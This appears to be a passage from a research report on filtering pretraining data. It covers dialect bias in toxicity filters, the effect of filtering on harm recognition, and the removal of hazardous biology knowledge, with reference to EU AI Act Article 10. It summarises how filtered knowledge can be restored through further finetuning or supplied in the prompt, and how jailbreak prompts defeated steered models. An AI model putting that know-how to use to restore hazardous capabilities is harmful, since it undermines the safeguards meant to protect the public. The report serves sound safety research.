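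This is good evidence of cause and effect, because Welbl and colleagues trained the models themselves and varied the filter. It is weaker evidence about current practice, because even their mildest threshold, 0.2, was far stricter than the 0.8 that Stranisci and Hardmeier chose for Perspective in line with earlier research. Some of the extra loss may also be an intended effect of filtering. If the tweets in African American English contained more swear words, a model trained to avoid swearing would predict them less well, even if it handled the other words well.

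Filtering also had some benefit for speakers of African American English, because the models responded to the dialect with less toxic text. When Welbl and colleagues had the models continue tweets written in it, human raters' average toxicity score for the continuations fell from 0.11 to 0.02 under the strictest filter. These estimates are rough because each setting had only 100 samples.

Xu and colleagues handled the problem of swearing better by comparing non-toxic tweets in African American English with versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English. They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and found that its perplexity (the exponential of its loss) rose disproportionately on African American English. It also rose more on tweets that mentioned minorities. One method roughly doubled perplexity on White-aligned English and more than quadrupled it on those tweets.

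Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare the detoxified models' continuations of 100 tweets with those of the original GPT-2. The detoxified models kept to the topic less well and wrote less fluently when the tweet was in African American English. All four detoxification methods were applied after pretraining, either by finetuning the model on non-toxic text or by steering or screening its output. The results show that biased toxicity labels can degrade a model's handling of a dialect, but not how much a pretraining filter would degrade it.

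*FineVision* (2025) cites 2024 research on models trained on captioned images, in which keeping only English captions made the model worse for underrepresented socioeconomic groups. The same filter improved the model's scores on tests centred on Western countries, so those tests alone would not have revealed the harm.

Current models still serve speakers of African American English less well. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave language models the same reasoning problems in standard American English and in African American English, and found a gap in every family of models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In a closer study of nine smaller open models, accuracy was about 3 percentage points lower on the dialect. Random typing errors or translation into another language lowered accuracy less, by 0.04 to 1.23 points.

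One possible cause of the accuracy gap was the way models split words into tokens, since standard tokenizers split the dialect into slightly more pieces. Yang tested this by making the models read one character at a time. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, which suggests that the main cause is what the models learned in training. A shortage of dialect text would fit that finding, but so would problems in later stages of training. Yang trained no models and says the experiments cannot identify where the gap arises.

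Filtering probably explains only part of any shortage. Without the word list, C4 would have contained about 50% more documents that the classifier labels African American English, but such documents would still have made up only roughly one in 900. Nobody has shown that this increase would noticeably narrow a 3-point gap, let alone close it.

Some of the bad service may come from text that filters left in. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models, including GPT-4, associated the writers of tweets in African American English with less prestigious jobs and with crime. This bias would be a particular concern in a model that scores CVs. A model could learn it from web pages that express such prejudices, in which case a better filter would reduce the bias and a weaker one would increase it.

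A convincing test would train two otherwise identical models on the same number of tokens, one from a corpus with a filter that developers actually use and one from the corpus without it. Researchers would then give both models paired questions or job applications in the dialect and the standard language, and compare the gap between the two language varieties in each model's results. Of the experiments described here, Welbl and colleagues' comes closest, but they used much stricter filtering and measured how well the models predicted text more than how useful they were.

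Article 10's representativeness requirement applies to the data itself, so a regulator could object to a high removal rate without proving that the finished system treats anyone worse. The duty to examine data for bias covers only biases likely to have an effect, so the regulator would need some evidence of an effect. At present, the provider's own tests on dialect applications would be better evidence than any removal rate.

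## Whether filtering weakens the ability to recognise harm

A filter that removes abusive text also removes examples from which a model could learn what abuse looks like. Some researchers therefore expect filtering to weaken harm recognition, a model's ability to identify toxic, hateful or dangerous content. Experiments on small models mostly support this, though the loss is modest unless the filter is strict. It is less clear how much of this loss later training can repair.

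### The proposed mechanism

A language model converts text into lists of numbers called activations, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. If toxicity has a distinct direction, a simple classifier can use it to measure how toxic a text is, and an engineer can push the activations the opposite way to make the output less toxic. But a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. The direction for a concept that is rare in the training data may overlap heavily with the directions for unrelated, more common concepts.

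Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, define the entanglement of a concept i as

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where each v is the concept's direction, a vector of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. They trained tiny networks with four dimensions on 12 artificial patterns. Twelve directions cannot all be perpendicular in four dimensions, and the highest entanglement among them cannot fall below √(8/44), or about 0.43. In practice it averaged around 0.8 for patterns with plenty of data. Patterns with little data were more entangled, and the difference shrank as the researchers added examples.

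If toxicity behaves like the rare patterns in the toy experiment, a filtered model should classify abuse less accurately and be harder to steer away from it. The experiment makes this plausible but can't establish it for real models. They have far more dimensions, and a filtered web corpus still contains quarrels, court reports and other text related to abuse.

### Removing toxic text from a corpus

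Longpre and colleagues tested detection directly in 2023. They filtered two corpora with the Perspective API at five thresholds and pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version. The corpora were C4 without its word-list filter and the Pile, a collection of 22 sources including books, code and academic papers.

They then finetuned every model on labelled examples and tested it on three collections: Social Bias Frames, which covers offensive stereotypes; ToxiGen, which contains subtle, machine-written statements about minorities; and two rounds of DynaHate, which people wrote to fool classifiers. The score was the percentage chance that a model ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50. To measure toxic generation, they had the non-finetuned models continue a range of prompts and counted the continuations that Perspective scored at 0.5 or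 higher.

The table gives the results for C4 as average percentage changes from the unfiltered model.

| Filter | Corpus kept | Identifying toxicity | Generating toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic pages removed | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Perspective above 0.95 removed | 97.7% | −0.7% | 0% |
| Perspective above 0.9 removed | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Perspective above 0.7 removed | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
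| Perspective above 0.5 removed | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Perspective above 0.3 removed | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| C4 word list | 78.6% | −1.8% | −25.6% |

On the Pile, the strictest filter reduced identification by 2.7% and toxic generation by 31.1%.

At a threshold of 0.5, toxic generation fell by about a third and identification by less than 2%, a trade-off many developers would accept. The strictest filter reduced identification more, mostly on the hardest test, the last round of DynaHate. The model's score there fell from 84.2 to 75.6, which means it ranked about 24% of the pairs wrongly, up from 16%. Its score on ToxiGen fell only from 91.1 to 90.2.

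The strictest filter also removed 39% of C4, so the model may have done worse because its training text was less varied. Other results make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Removing the *least* toxic pages improved identification, even though it also made the corpus smaller. When Longpre and colleagues removed whole sources from the Pile, identification fell by 1.3% without the books, which were the most toxic source and made up 7% of the data, but rose by 0.2% without the code and mathematics, which made up 19%.

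The smallest differences in the table deserve little weight, because Longpre and colleagues did not repeat their training runs. They also report two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, one alongside the toxicity filters and the other alongside the quality filters. On Social Bias Frames, these baselines are 91.2 and 93.1. The model trained without the least toxic pages scored 93.2, which is 2.0 points above the lower baseline but only 0.1 above the higher one. The fall of 8.6 points on DynaHate is much harder to attribute to chance.

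Unlike toxicity filters, quality filters generally improved toxicity identification. The strictest quality filter kept only 45.6% of C4 but raised identification by 1.8% and toxic generation by 9.6%. The caption above these figures wrongly describes a decrease in identification, probably because its wording comes from the nearly identical caption for the toxicity filters. The figures, the paper's main text and its chart all show an increase, except for a negligible 0.1% fall with the mildest filter.

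This is further evidence that a smaller corpus does not necessarily weaken a model's ability to recognise harm. It also fits the proposed mechanism, because a quality classifier can leave much of the toxic text in place, as Stranisci and Hardmeier found.

### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

Li and colleagues, by contrast, added abuse to a fairly clean corpus. They trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with very little moderation. The six mixtures nominally ranged from 0% to 25% 4chan in steps of five points. The reported totals of 20.1 billion tokens for the smallest corpus and 25.7 billion for the largest imply that the most toxic mixture was closer to 22% 4chan. They trained two models on each mixture to reduce the influence of chance.

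To test detection, they showed each model four worked examples and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" as to whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic. Detection improved consistently as the share of 4chan rose. They report this result only as a curve, without a table of scores, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Average scores on eight standard benchmarks of general ability were 51% or 52% for every mixture. The models with more 4chan had also trained on more text in total, but the stable benchmark scores suggest that the extra text was not the main reason detection improved.

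Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the activations of each attention head (one of the model's small processing units) whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic. On average, the probes were more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one, by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval). This gain is small, but the model with 4chan data also had more heads on which the probes were very accurate, and engineers adjust those heads to steer a model.

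The largest effects were on detoxification. Without steering, the model trained on 10% 4chan data continued ToxiGen prompts with more toxic text than the clean model did, with toxicity scores of 49.5 and 41.4 out of 100. Li and colleagues then steered both models by shifting the activations of 30 heads away from toxicity as the models wrote. Weak steering lowered the score to 16.3 for the model trained with 4chan data but only to 36.3 for the clean one.

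Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so a fair comparison has to include this effect. Strong steering reduced the clean model's toxicity to 19.8 but raised its loss on ordinary text from 2.60 to 2.88. The model with 4chan was less toxic than that with only weak steering, and its loss was 2.65. The advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, where medium steering of the model with 4chan and strong steering of the clean model gave similar toxicity, 14.3 and 13.3, at almost the same loss.

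Other detoxification methods benefited from the 4chan data to different degrees. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the toxicity score was 27.5 for the model with 10% 4chan data and 38.9 for the clean one. After ordinary finetuning, the scores were 37.6 and 39.3. Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. The attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the model with 4chan data and 46% on the clean one, a difference that could well be due to chance.

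When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the clean model under the same steering.

### Why the effects differ in size

Both studies found that training on toxic text helps a model recognise it, but they differ in how much it seems to help. The clearest comparison is on ToxiGen, which both used. The strictest filter lowered the score of Longpre and colleagues' model by less than one point, whereas in Li and colleagues' models, detection improved steadily as the share of 4chan in the training data rose.

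Finetuning is the most likely reason. Longpre and colleagues trained every model on many labelled examples of the task, which could make up for much of what it had missed in pretraining. A model that gets only four examples in its prompt relies much more on what it has already learned. Longpre and colleagues suspected that their results would carry over to prompted models but did not test this.

The models were similar in size, but Longpre and colleagues' settings imply about 185 billion tokens of pretraining, counting repeats, at least seven times as many as Li and colleagues used. Even a small proportion of abuse left in such a corpus could provide a useful number of examples.

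The two experiments also used different toxic text. Perspective flags many kinds of web page and book, including erotic fiction and discussions of abuse, while 4chan is a single, very hostile forum. Removing everything Perspective flags therefore loses more variety than leaving out 4chan. Li and colleagues also call their highest proportion of 4chan data exaggerated and advise against using it. Neither experiment therefore measures how an ordinary filter affects a model that a company uses through prompts alone.

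### Teaching recognition later

A defender of filtering can reply that a developer could teach a model to recognise abuse after pretraining, using examples the developer has chosen and labelled. The developer could also leave the task to a separate detector.

Some developers already divide the work roughly this way. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed sexual and other "not safe for work" content from the corpus. They then trained a second model specifically on safety and used it as one of two teachers for the final model. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of research on harmful content, lists finetuning among the most effective ways to adapt a language model to detect such content, including subtle insults and implied hatred.

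*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) supports the survey with an experiment in which a 3-billion-parameter Llama model became better at identifying implicit hate speech in a separate collection of tweets after finetuning on 20,000 ToxiGen prompts. But the experiment did not compare models pretrained with and without toxic text, so it cannot show whether a heavily filtered model would learn as well. Longpre and colleagues' test is more informative on that point because they gave all their models the same finetuning, and the heavily filtered one still did worse on DynaHate.

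Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether removing a subject from pretraining data weakens a model's ability to recognise it. They removed medical text from the pretraining data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, then trained probes on the models to distinguish medical tokens from others. The probes did only slightly worse on filtered models than on unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models grew. In the smallest models, however, removing individual medical tokens made a finer distinction, between neurology and infectious disease, substantially harder.

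They also trained the largest models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. The model pretrained on data with individual medical tokens removed refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model pretrained on data with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. The result for document removal is more relevant to current practice, since most pretraining filters remove whole documents.

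Rathi and Radford also give a convincing reason why toxicity should be harder to handle this way than medicine. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to recognise unfamiliar vocabulary, but toxic sentences often consist of familiar words. Every word of "people like you shouldn't be allowed to vote" probably appears in a filtered model's training data, so the model can't identify what is wrong with the sentence by looking for unfamiliar words. EleutherAI similarly suggests that exposure to harmful text may help a model resist tendencies such as toxicity, but that the same does not apply to precise scientific knowledge.

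*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against relying on later training alone. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on safe text and varied when they began adding harmful web text, which they had rewritten with explanations or turned into refusals. Models that never received this rewritten material were the most likely to complete harmful requests under standard text generation. After further training that included safety examples, models that had received the material midway through pretraining were still safer than those that had never received it. Earlier exposure also made safe and unsafe text slightly easier to separate in the models' activations, and the improvement was larger when the researchers tagged harmful passages.

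This extends the case for exposure beyond insults and slurs, but it doesn't show that a model needs unedited abusive text. Rewriting harmful text, a method Sam and colleagues took from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), may give a model enough to learn from.

A separate detector avoids some of these difficulties because it can be small and specialised. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) presents HarmFormer, a 149-million-parameter model finetuned on labelled web documents to detect harmful content. It reached an F1 score of 85%, a measure that combines the share of harmful documents a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. HateBERT performed worst of the models tried as starting points, even though it had received extra pretraining on posts from banned Reddit communities. Exposure to abuse therefore does not guarantee better detection, particularly when the new task defines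 harm differently.

But a detector also has to learn from harmful text, so a developer that relies on one must keep some of what its filter removed. The detector may also inherit biases from toxicity labels, including bias against African American English.

On balance, the reply is convincing for blatant abuse and for systems that receive plenty of task-specific training, but less so for indirect or disguised abuse.

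### Systems that exist to detect abuse

These findings matter most to providers of high-risk systems that must recognise threats or harassment, such as software that ranks emergency calls or searches staff messages. Providers could try to make up for filtering by adding labelled examples of abuse, but Longpre and colleagues' results suggest that they should not assume this has worked.

An overall accuracy score may not reveal that filtering has weakened a tool's ability to recognise harm. Suppose a provider tests a workplace tool on 1,000 abusive messages, of which 900 are blatant and 100 are veiled. With an unfiltered model, the tool finds 95% of the blatant messages and 70% of the veiled ones, or 925 in total. With a filtered model, it finds the same share of blatant messages but only 55% of the veiled ones, or 910 in total. The overall rate falls by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance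 in a test of this size, yet the tool now misses nearly half of the veiled abuse. To measure the loss reliably, the provider needs a separate and much larger set of veiled messages.

If the tool fails that test, the provider can finetune the model further, choose a less filtered model or train its own detector. Article 10 would clearly apply to the training data for that detector. If the tool passes, a regulator would find it harder to argue that the filtered corpus had left an important gap.

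The models in these experiments had about 3 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not fully apply to frontier models. Larger models train on much more text, which may contain plenty of abuse even after filtering. If 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus were abuse that the filter had missed, the model would train on 15 billion tokens of it, nearly three times the amount of 4chan text in Li and colleagues' most toxic mixture. Rathi and Radford found that the recognition gap closes with scale, which also suggests that larger models would lose less. But they found that filtering removed medical ability more effectively as models grew, so a larger model might recognise a filtered subject without understanding it well enough to judge difficult cases.

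## Removing hazardous knowledge

The case for filtering is strongest for dangerous knowledge. A model can compose an insult from ordinary words, but it can't give accurate instructions for a difficult laboratory procedure unless it has learned the facts or someone supplies them. If the developer removes the relevant text before pretraining, the model can reveal much less.

Developers more often train a finished model to refuse certain requests than filter hazardous text out of its pretraining data. But the knowledge stays in the model, and a little finetuning can make it accessible again. Teaching that knowledge to a model that never learned it takes suitable text, some expertise and more computing power.

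This difference matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies if a safeguard fails. For the same reason, Measure 5.1 of the EU's Code of Practice encourages filtering more strongly for these models than for those that stay on a company's servers.

### The *Deep Ignorance* pipeline

Researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested this argument in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some not. Their target was not actual weapons instructions but "proxy" knowledge, meaning published, fairly harmless biology that is related to biological threats. They measured it with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test written by specialists. The full filter works in three stages:

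1. The team builds a blocklist. It started from 24,453 scientific papers on the target subjects and 66,360 on general biology. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 of the target papers and then checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk. After dropping terms that were also common in general biology, the team had 6,178 left.
2. The blocklist sorts the whole corpus. A document with fewer than two listed terms stays in without further checks, which settles about 92% of cases at very little cost.
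3. A classifier scores the rest. The team finetuned ModernBERT, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents, including target papers rewritten as lectures, articles and exams so that the classifier would detect the same knowledge outside a journal. The filter splits long documents into chunks and discards the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

The full procedure added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, so saving computation is a weak reason to use a cruder filter.

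The threshold was 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a document could fail even if the classifier gave it a 98% chance of being harmless. The team chose to remove too much rather than too little. The filter's strongest version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist had flagged.

### What the filtered models knew

Training had two phases. The main one used 500 billion tokens of web text, and the final one used 50 billion tokens with a much higher share of scientific papers and worked questions. The table gives the share of documents removed in each phase and the resulting test scores. Random guessing scores 25% on either version of the dangerous-knowledge test. The "general" column is the average score on four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

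| Filter | Removed, main phase | Removed, final phase | Dangerous knowledge, options shown | Dangerous knowledge, options hidden | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone | 8.4% | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with classifier in final phase | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as chance when the answer options were hidden, but kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance when the options were shown. Some of that remaining advantage may be skill at multiple-choice tests, although the team had already dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

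General ability hardly declined. The higher average in the last row comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, because the team replaced the filtered text by repeating some of the remaining text. The results therefore don't show how filtering affects a developer who has no text to spare.

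The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on text about the target subjects. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards applied after pretraining did. The team also tested harmless training, using Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking, a rival safeguard that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own customers is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident.

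The protection is limited, however. Enough further training can restore the knowledge, and EleutherAI concedes that the amount of training its models withstood is not very large in absolute terms. A filtered model can also use dangerous information from the prompt or a search tool. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood every attack the team tried.

The result in *Deep Ignorance* also does not carry over to abusive text, so a developer who wants to justify a toxicity filter needs other evidence. The paper reports similar tests on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*, one of them pretrained on data without toxic and otherwise harmful text. That filtering made the model only slightly more resistant to further training, and more vulnerable to some manipulative prompts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes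 that filtering seems to work better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole text, even if only one paragraph is a problem. Rathi and Radford tried to remove only the tokens that carry the unwanted knowledge, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In place of the usual objective, their models maximise

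Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 0 for a token that a classifier has flagged and 1 for any other. A document filter in effect sets mₜ to 0 for every token in a flagged document. In the milder version of token filtering, the model still receives the flagged words as context for later ones but does not learn to predict them. In the stricter version, a placeholder also hides them from the model.

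Labelling single tokens is difficult because the meaning of a word like "virus" depends on whether the text is about influenza or computers. Rathi and Radford took their first labels from the internal features of an existing language model, Gemma 2. They selected about 600 features whose descriptions concerned medicine, and counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens, so that it covered a phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. Then they trained a much smaller classifier on these labels to process the corpus with less compute.

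Filtering tokens can be considerably more precise than filtering whole documents. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. If the flagged documents were of average length, removing them would discard non-medical text amounting to about 9% of the corpus. Document filtering also misses medical passages in documents on other subjects. In a comparison using 521-million-parameter models and a range of filtering thresholds, token filtering could always impair medical prediction as much as document filtering did while impairing biology prediction less.

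They also measured how far filtering sets a model back:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with the stricter form of token filtering.

A newer comparison is less favourable to token filtering on precision. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters and measured how much each filter raised their loss on the correct answers to exam questions. In the largest models, where each filter removed about a fifth of the tokens, document filtering raised the loss by 1.27 on medicine and 0.44 on biology, while token filtering raised it by 3.04 and 1.01. Token filtering removed far more medical knowledge, but with both filters the loss rose about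 a third as much on biology as on medicine. This is not a direct test of precision, because the two filters differed so much in their effect, but token filtering's advantage may be smaller on exam questions than on predicting text.

Glarou and Jaggi's own method adjusts the model at regular intervals during pretraining so that it predicts some of the removed documents worse. This raised the loss by 4.09 on medicine and only 0.59 on biology, and undoing it took about 20 times as much further training as undoing document filtering alone.

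A developer can also reverse filtering on purpose. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it began only after 40% of training, which suggests that a model can learn a subject fairly quickly late in training. A developer who has kept the removed text could therefore add it at the end, instead of starting again, and offer the fuller model to trusted users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) has the same aim. An outsider would usually have less suitable text and less computing power, but these practical obstacles may not last.

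### What laboratories have published

Anthropic has published the most useful figures of any large developer. Chen and colleagues filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data and tested the resulting model on WMDP questions. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance, or (33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25). Scores did not drop significantly on any of the harmless tests, which covered prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, chemistry and biology. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a filter would affect a frontier model.

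Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test score can be a poor guide to its value as a filter. A large model that followed written instructions had the highest F1 score, 0.96, compared with 0.94 for a small finetuned model. But when they used the large model to recheck documents the small one had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the machine-written documents in their test set were too unlike real web pages. A regulator who receives only a filter's accuracy score should therefore ask what documents the developer measured it on.

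OpenAI has disclosed less. Its *gpt oss* model card, which covers two open-weight models, mentions removing harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". For its later GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes safety classifiers that reduce harmful or sensitive content in the data, such as sexual material involving minors. *Deep Ignorance* noted in 2025 that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, still lists filters tailored to individual harms as future work.

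Developers of specialised biology models have gone further. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM3-open's developers excluded a large set of viral proteins from its training data, and that Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. To measure the effect of such exclusions, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues pretrained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins.

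One test measured how well models predict the effects of mutations on a protein. As the models grew, those trained on filtered data improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, with a wide confidence interval of 13% to 60%. On other proteins, they improved 99% as much. The filter was therefore selective, but its effect was not durable, because a modest amount of further training on relevant data could restore the lost performance.

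### The harmless biology and medicine that disappears

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out that a developer with an imperfect hazard filter must either keep some dangerous text or lose some useful text. *Deep Ignorance* provides unusually good evidence of such losses, because the team published examples of what its filter removed.

The examples are a random sample of the documents that the filter removed even with the classifier in use. They include papers on whether infections cause Crohn's disease, on blood cells from hepatitis B patients and on how immune cells contribute to the rejection of transplanted lungs. The filter also removed a Wikipedia article on combining antibiotics, and documents unrelated to medicine, such as a report on oil prices during the pandemic, an article on a cancelled basketball tournament and advice on protecting software from copying. Two examples from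 each source are too few to calculate an error rate, but EleutherAI accepts that the rate is probably high.

The blocklist alone flagged 8.42% of the roughly 410 million documents in the main phase, or about 34.5 million. In a milder version that the team also trained, the classifier reviewed those documents with its threshold at 0.5 and discarded only 0.94% of the corpus, or 3.9 million documents. If the classifier is roughly right at that threshold, about eight in nine of the flagged documents did not contain the target knowledge. The results in the table are for the stricter versions, so they do not show whether the milder one would have been enough, which a provider relying on the phrase "to the best extent possible" in Article 10 would need to know.

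The general benchmarks could easily miss such a loss. The team tested harmless biology with high school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genomics because they overlap too much with the hazardous knowledge being filtered out. A filtered model is most likely to lack legitimate knowledge in those fields. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively hurt ordinary chemistry and biology most.

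Whether the loss matters under Article 10 depends on the system. Software that summarises letters about knee operations probably needs little of the missing text. A tool that helps doctors treat infections needs much of it. If EU law on medical devices makes that tool high-risk, its provider would have to explain why data with little research on hepatitis or antibiotics is complete enough for the purpose. In this kind of conflict, a filter removes relevant, harmless text by mistake.

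A model that lacks medical knowledge may also output a wrong answer instead of "I don't know." Rathi and Radford asked their chat models whether diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, can be corrected. The unfiltered model's answer listed laser surgery and injections. The answer from the model trained without medical documents described a rare condition in which the pancreas makes too little insulin. That model was small and its developers had removed the documents deliberately, so a hazard filter would do less damage. But the example shows why a medical provider should test a filtered model on the diseases the provider's tool will cover.

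A biosecurity system may need to learn from the dangerous text that a hazard filter removes. For example, software that checks orders for synthetic DNA might have to explain to staff why an order looks suspicious, and a perfect filter would remove much of what it has to recognise. Such software is probably not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the gap might not breach Article 10, but it could make the software worse at preventing the harm that motivated the filter. Vaccine researchers have a similar problem with the filtered protein models. Most of the loss that Maiwald and colleagues measured on viral mutations came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV.

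In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models could answer questions about the missing subject if the relevant passage was in the prompt. This weakness of filtering helps these users, since a hospital could connect its tool to current treatment guidelines and a biosecurity company could supply its own restricted documents. This probably works better for looking up facts than for making judgements, because the test passages contained the answers, whereas a patient's symptoms seldom match a paragraph in a guideline.

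### Losing a subject and losing a language

When training data lacks a subject, the gap affects only systems whose tasks involve that subject, so a provider can reasonably state the limit in the instructions, such as "not for infectious diseases" for a medical tool. A missing dialect, however, can affect any system that its speakers use, and few customers could use a product that excluded everyone who writes in a certain way.

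The legal tests also differ. Losing a subject mainly raises the question of whether the data is complete for the intended purpose. Losing a group's language also makes the data less representative and could produce the kind of discrimination that Article 10 requires providers to look for.

The loss of a subject from the training data is usually easier to notice and repair than the loss of a dialect. The developer chose to remove the subject, so it can tell customers about the gap and measure it with existing exams, and the missing papers are still in journals and libraries. A dialect is removed unintentionally, so the loss may not have been measured, and it is harder to replace because much of what the dialect's speakers say to each other was never on the web.

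But a hazard filter can also affect groups unevenly. Its blocklist may cover the diseases of some regions more than others. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* includes the scientific name of the tiger mosquito, which spreads dengue, so it could remove public health advice for places where dengue is common. The classifier also had a problem with language because the team had trained it only on English. It rejected a set of English-to-French translation exercises with sentences about vector graphics and drought monitoring. The team suspects that the many translation exercises in that part of the data caused some of the false alarms. If so, a filter for dangerous biology may also remove harmless writing in languages its developers never tested.

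## Techniques that reduce the loss

Most of the losses described so far occur because developers apply one threshold to everybody's writing and delete whatever scores above it. Developers can change either practice, and they can also add text back. Some of these remedies are suited to missing dialects and others to missing subjects.

### Separate thresholds

A toxicity classifier that scores a dialect too high will wrongly remove a larger share of it than of the standard language at almost any threshold applied to both. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that the false-positive rate (the share of harmless text that a classifier flags) was higher for African American English than for standard American English at every threshold except the extremes. Loosening the filter for all text would therefore still leave a gap between the two rates, and would also let through more abuse in the standard language.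 The developer could instead set a looser threshold for the dialect alone.

To do this, it needs a sample of dialect texts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. It runs the existing classifier on the sample, calculates both error rates at each possible threshold and picks a threshold. *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification* (2021) presents an algorithm that automates this choice by estimating how scores are distributed within each group, then repeatedly adjusting the groups' thresholds until they stabilize. During filtering, a dialect detector determines which threshold applies to each document.

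Suppose a corpus has 10,000 texts in a dialect, 500 of them harmful. The common threshold removes 30% of the harmless texts and 90% of the harmful ones. A looser threshold removes 3% of the harmless texts and 60% of the harmful ones.

| | Common threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts removed | 2,850 | 285 |
| Harmful texts removed | 450 | 300 |
| Harmful texts left in | 50 | 200 |
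| Harmful share of what is left | 0.7% | 2.1% |

The looser threshold keeps 2,565 more harmless texts and 150 more harmful ones, about 17 to one. This seems a good trade if the harmful texts are insults, especially since Li and colleagues found that some toxic text helps a model recognise abuse. But if they are instructions for growing a pathogen, 150 more could defeat the purpose of the filter.

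This technique addresses Article 10's requirement that data be sufficiently representative more directly than the others do. It is also an obvious way for a provider to counter a bias it has found in its own filter.

### Why dialect detection goes wrong

The worked case assumes that the developer knows which texts are in the dialect. Deas and colleagues found that the usual detector for African American English was wrong more often than right, and least accurate when its confidence scores were highest, so raising the confidence cut-off would not help. The errors occur partly because rappers' names trigger the detector and partly because dialects share features. The annotators noticed a text in Hawaiian Creole, for example, that could be mistaken for African American English written online.

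If the detector finds 60% of the dialect texts, and 45% of the texts it labels as dialect are in the dialect, the looser threshold saves 1,539 harmless dialect texts instead of 2,565. It also applies to about 7,300 texts that are not in the dialect. If many of those are spam or pornography, the filter will let more of that through.

Better dialect labels are hard to get. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection* (2021) describes lowering the dialect detector's cut-off from the usual 0.8 to 0.6 because toxic-language datasets contained so few tweets in the target dialect. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, favors dialect labels from human annotators, or methods that need no such labels, and warns that a detected dialect can serve as a proxy for race. Sorting text by dialect may therefore require legal permission to process sensitive data.

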